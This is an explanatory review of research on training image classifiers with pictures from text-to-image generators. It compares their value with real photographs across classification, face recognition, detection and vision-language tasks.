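Flipping or cropping a photo of a worm snake only alters that photo, so researchers have also used text-to-image models to generate pictures of other worm snakes. These models are neural networks trained on large collections of image-text pairs, and most recent ones are diffusion models. During training, software adds random noise to an image and the network learns to remove it, using the caption as a guide. To generate a new image, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the user's text description (the prompt).

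### Where the label comes from

Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, had a language model write captions for each category, such as "a close-up of a pink rose in bloom". A text-to-image model then generated images from these captions. Each image got the label of the category in its prompt, so nobody had to look at the images to label them.

The label therefore comes from the prompt and may not match the picture. A prompt for "crane" could produce a bird or a machine. Details can also be wrong. An Airbus A320 has one engine on each wing, but Geng and colleagues found that many of their generated A320s had the wrong engines or wheels. Such mistakes are systematic, so more pictures from the same model will not average them out.

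Geng and colleagues filtered out some of the bad pictures using CLIP, a network that scores how well a text fits an image, and kept the highest-scoring 30% in each category. This should catch a "dog" picture with no dog in it, but probably not an extra engine.

In *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) made 54 versions of ImageNet, each with 1.3 million generated images, and tested classifiers trained on them on real photographs. The table shows the results for Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, with only the category name as the prompt. A setting called guidance controls how closely the image follows the prompt. Recognisability measures how well an existing classifier could name the images, and diversity measures how much images of the same category differed.

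| Guidance | Recognisability | Diversity | Accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 48.1% |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 41.6% |
| 7.5 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 31.2% |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 26.1% |

Strong guidance made the pictures easier to recognise but worse for training, because they became too alike. More varied prompts helped. When the prompts were captions that software had written for real ImageNet photographs, accuracy rose to 55.0% with images from Stable Diffusion and 61.5% with images from Google's Imagen. But producing such captions requires real photographs.

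### Generated and real images in equal numbers

In *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification* (2023), Azizi, Kornblith and colleagues fine-tuned the image generator Imagen on ImageNet's training photographs so that its pictures fitted the dataset's categories better. They then trained classifiers on 1.2 million real images, on 1.2 million generated ones, and on both. A 50-layer ResNet reached 76.39% accuracy with real images, 69.24% with generated ones and 78.17% with both. Across twelve set-ups, training on generated images alone lowered accuracy by 6 to 8 points compared with real images, while adding them to the real ones raised it by 0.3 to 1.8 points.

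The gap for the 50-layer network may be smaller than it looks. The paper also reports the same 69.24% for a simpler training recipe, and real images gave only 73.09% with that recipe.

Adding the generated images cut the error from 23.61% to 21.83%. As a rough estimate, based on the exponent of 0.309 that Hestness and colleagues measured, the same reduction would otherwise take 1.29 times as many real photographs, or about 370,000 more. On that estimate, one real photograph was worth about three generated ones.

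Accuracy peaked with 1.2 million generated images added, fell back to about its starting level with 4.8 million, and was 2.7 points below that level with 10.8 million, when nine-tenths of the training set was generated. Azizi and colleagues suggest that bias in the generator may explain the decline. With images only 64 pixels wide, accuracy was still rising at 10.8 million.

Fan and colleagues found that the loss followed a power law from 125,000 to 4 million generated training images, but with a flatter slope than for real ones. The next table gives accuracy on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of test photographs similar to ImageNet's. Both generators used captions of real photographs as prompts.

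| Training images | Real | Stable Diffusion | Imagen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 45.1% | 29.5% | 35.6% |
| 500,000 | 55.7% | 36.7% | 42.4% |
| 1 million | 66.7% | 45.3% | 51.1% |
| 4 million | – | 52.7% | 57.6% |
| 64 million | – | 55.0% | – |

For training, a million Stable Diffusion images were equivalent to about 250,000 real ones, a ratio of about 4 to 1. But 64 million were equivalent to slightly fewer than 500,000 real ones, a ratio of more than 128 to 1. Fan and colleagues suspect that the network was too small to benefit from more than about 4 million images. Its size cannot be the whole explanation, since the same network reached 66.7% with a million real photographs.

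When the error curve for generated images has a flatter slope than the curve for real ones, generated images become less useful relative to real ones as the dataset grows. If the exponent is b₁ for real images and b₂ for generated ones, n generated images are equivalent to a number of real ones proportional to n^(b₂/b₁). For example, if b₂ is half of b₁, 100 times as many generated images are equivalent to only 10 times as many real ones.

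Fan and colleagues trace most of the shortfall to categories that the generator cannot draw correctly. In some other categories, error fell faster with generated images than with real ones.

Models trained on generated images also did better than those trained on real photographs when tested on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions. With a million training images of each kind, accuracy was 52.9% for Stable Diffusion images and 40.3% for photographs. The prompts came from 80 templates, some of them for drawings or paintings, so the generated images probably resembled the test set more closely than the photographs did.

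The same study trained networks on image-text pairs and tested them on 15 other datasets. Training on 371 million generated images gave an average score of 48.8%, just below the 49.8% from 16 million real ones, despite using more than 23 times as many images. Combining the two helped much more when data were scarce. Adding a generated image to each of a million real pairs raised the score from 9.9% to 16.5%, almost as much as doubling the number of real pairs (17.6%). With 371 million pairs, the gain was only 0.4 points.

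### 600,000 generated faces for 110,000 real ones

The most direct measurement of how many generated images are worth one real image comes from face recognition. In *AugGen*, Rahimi, Teney and Marcel (2025) trained a generator on 160,000 real photographs of about 10,000 people and no other data. The generator normally produces a particular person's face from a list of about 10,000 numbers, with a 1 for that person and 0 for everyone else. The researchers instead set two people's entries to 0.8, which produced a face with features of both, and labelled it as a new person. They chose 0.8 by testing which value gave faces that looked like one another but unlike either of the two originals.

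The table shows the share of matching pairs that the recognition network accepted on a standard test, with the threshold set to accept one in 100,000 non-matching pairs.

| Added to the 160,000 real images | Matching pairs accepted |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.8% |
| 200,000 generated | 83.1% |
| 600,000 generated | 85.0% |
| 80,000 real | 83.5% |
| 110,000 real | 85.0% |
| 640,000 real | 92.3% |

Adding 600,000 generated images had the same effect as adding 110,000 real ones, a ratio of about 5.5 to 1. Generated images became less useful relative to real ones as the researchers added more. The first 200,000 generated faces were equivalent to about 72,000 real ones (2.8 to 1), and the next 400,000 matched only about 38,000 more (roughly 10 to 1), estimated by linear interpolation between the measured points. A similar number of real photographs worked far better than the 600,000 generated ones.

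This generator was trained on no outside photographs, so the gain must come from making better use of the original 160,000, as with other kinds of augmentation. Imagen and Stable Diffusion were trained on huge outside collections, so a classifier trained on their pictures may improve only because it is learning indirectly from those collections.

### Retrieving the generator's own training images

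Geng and colleagues object to generated training images because whatever a generator can draw of an A320, it learned from its own training images. A theorem called the data processing inequality states that processing data cannot add information about its original source. Generated images should therefore be compared with the relevant photographs from the generator's training set, but earlier studies had often compared them with a general collection.

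Geng and colleagues compared images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5 with real images from its training set, LAION-2B, which was public. For five recognition tasks, they searched the dataset's 2 billion image-text pairs for captions or images that matched the category names, and generated pictures for the same categories. They then applied the same filter to both sets and fine-tuned a CLIP network on each.

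With equal numbers of images, the retrieved photographs matched or beat the generated pictures on every task. The gap was widest for classifying types of aircraft. On that task, the original network scored 64.9% after a final classifier was trained on the task's own labelled images. Fine-tuning the network on 139,000 generated pictures raised this to 68.7%, while the same number of retrieved photographs raised it to 82.7%. It took 500,000 generated pictures to match 15,000 retrieved photographs.

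Even that match depended on the final classifier. Without it, the network fine-tuned on 500,000 generated pictures scored 28.9%, compared with 39.5% for the one fine-tuned on 15,000 photographs. Adding generated pictures to the full retrieved set lowered accuracy.

To find out why, the researchers added noise to the retrieved photographs and used Stable Diffusion to redraw them. This kept most of the content but added the generator's typical flaws, such as blurred edges. Any amount of redrawing lowered accuracy on aircraft, while ImageNet accuracy dropped noticeably only when the redrawing was fairly strong. Moderately redrawn photographs still gave better results than pictures generated from text. Both the visual flaws and the wrong content therefore contributed to the gap.

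The theorem limits the information in generated images, but they can still be useful because a network may not extract all the information in the photographs it already has, as the experiment with faces shows. But on this evidence, retrieval is the better first choice for a team that can search the generator's training set.

### Rare diseases, private scans and missing views

Retrieval fails when few relevant images exist. *Synthetic Data Alone is Enough?* (2026) tests generated images in this situation, using rare childhood diseases that affect the face. The network FaceNet identified 13.27% of cases after training on generated faces and 9.91% after training on real ones. Another network, DenseNet, identified 11.50% with generated faces and 15.93% with real ones. The generated sets could also be larger than the real one, so the comparison does not show how many generated images would replace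 one real image. All of these scores are far too low for diagnosis.

Generators also have difficulty with rare subjects. Udandarao and colleagues found that the same concepts are rare in many web collections, so a generator trained on one of these collections sees few examples of those concepts.

Privacy is another reason to generate images, since a hospital that cannot share its scans may be willing to share images from a generator trained on them. Geng and colleagues cite a study that adapted Stable Diffusion to real medical images and trained a classifier on its output. The classifier outperformed one trained on images retrieved from LAION. But Rahimi and colleagues warn that datasets made with diffusion models often leak training data, so a hospital would have to check that its generated scans do not reproduce those of real patients.

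Generated images can also show views that nobody has photographed. *SynGallery* (2026) used catalogue photographs of paintings to generate pictures of the same works as a visitor might see them in a gallery. A model trained on 12,403 of these gallery views scored 73.47 on a test of recognising paintings, compared with 67.18 for one trained on the same number of catalogue photographs. The result shows the value of views that the catalogue lacks, but visitors could take such photographs, so it doesn't show whether generating views that are impossible to photograph would help. Geng and colleagues suggest generating combinations of objects that are absent from the generator's training set, but they did not test this.

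### Repeated training on generated data

If each new generator learns from the output of the last, rare subjects gradually disappear. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, cite a 2024 finding by Shumailov and colleagues that repeated training on model outputs erases the least common examples in the original data. Suppose one image in 1,000 shows a rare subject, and each generator learns from 1,000 images. The next training set has a 37% chance of containing no images of that subject, and if it contains none, the subject cannot return. Images of common subjects drift too. Suppose a model learns only an average, and its squared error after n real examples is s. If each later round uses only n examples generated by the round before, it adds another s, and the error reaches 10s by the tenth round. If every later round also includes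 the n original examples, the error never exceeds 4s/3, because the real data pull the estimate back. An image generator is far more complicated, so this explains why keeping the real data helps but not how much a team must keep.

### Results with newer generators

By late 2026, generated images had matched real ones as training data on some narrow tasks, but the evidence does not show that they had done so for recognising or locating everyday objects. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, 2026) compared thirteen open image generators released between 2022 and 2025. The researchers trained classifiers on each generator's pictures of 200 ImageNet categories and tested them on real photographs. With simple prompts, accuracy fell as the generators became newer, although the pictures looked better and followed the prompts more closely.

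Object detection showed the same decline. The researchers used SAM 3 to label both the real and the generated images. Scores are out of 100.

| Training images | Generator released | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | 20.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | October 2022 | 11.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | February 2024 | 11.0 |
| Flux-dev | August 2024 | 6.5 |
| Lumina 2 | January 2025 | 6.1 |
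| Qwen-Image | August 2025 | 3.1 |

The newer models tended to produce attractive, typical examples that covered only part of the variety in real photographs. A classifier trained on real photographs could recognise the generated images fairly easily, but one trained on generated images did poorly on real photographs. Detailed captions of real images made the generated images more varied and more useful, but barely improved their textures. Part of the texture problem comes from the way many generators compress images. Training on real photographs that had been through Stable Diffusion 1.5's compression step lowered accuracy from 73.0% to 70.5%.

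These results may understate what the newer models can do. The team used a single guidance setting, but Fan and colleagues found that the best setting differed between generators. The comparison also left out closed commercial models and models released after 2025.

Choosing among generated images can recover some of the missing variety. In *Post-Generation Curation of Synthetic Images via Homogeneous-Heterogeneous Splitting*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) matched each real photograph to the most similar image in its category. They classed photographs that were the closest match for at least one other as typical, and the rest as unusual. Generated images resembled the typical group more. They then selected generated images that were realistic but not repetitive, and matched the performance of real data with up to 40% fewer generated images. However, their generators had been trained on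 the real datasets, so a team would still have to collect those first.

Results are mixed for vision-language models that answer questions about pictures. *VisionFoundry* (2026) replaced natural images with pictures generated from their captions and kept the same training questions and answers. Training on the generated pictures raised scores on five tests by 0.3 to 2.6 points compared with the natural images, with the largest gain on questions about three-dimensional scenes. In *SIMIT* (2026), 2,000 generated examples fell short of 2,000 real ones on the tests where real data helped most. They achieved 79% of the real data's gain on SeedBench but only 7% on RefCOCO, which tests whether a model can find the object that a phrase describes. The researchers had switched off two parts of their method to keep the number of examples equal, so the full method might do better.

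Training on more generated images does not necessarily close the gap with training on real ones. *Real Data Closes Synthetic-to-Real Gap in Optical Chemical Structure Recognition* (2026) trained models to read diagrams of molecules, using images drawn by ordinary software rather than a text-to-image model. Accuracy did not improve steadily as the number of molecules rose from 200,000 to 7 million. On diagrams from an outside database, the models read between 30.0% and 35.8% exactly right.

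A low error on generated images can also be misleading. Odunlami and colleagues prove that if a generator never produces some kinds of real image, a sufficiently flexible classifier can be almost perfect on generated images and wrong on nearly all of the missing kinds. They deliberately built such a classifier using 32,200 pictures from four current generators, and its error was 0.5% on generated images and 99.25% on real ones. Networks trained in the usual way did not fail like this, and those with lower error on generated images tended to have lower error on real ones too. A team can therefore use generated images for a first comparison of its models but needs real photographs to measure their error.
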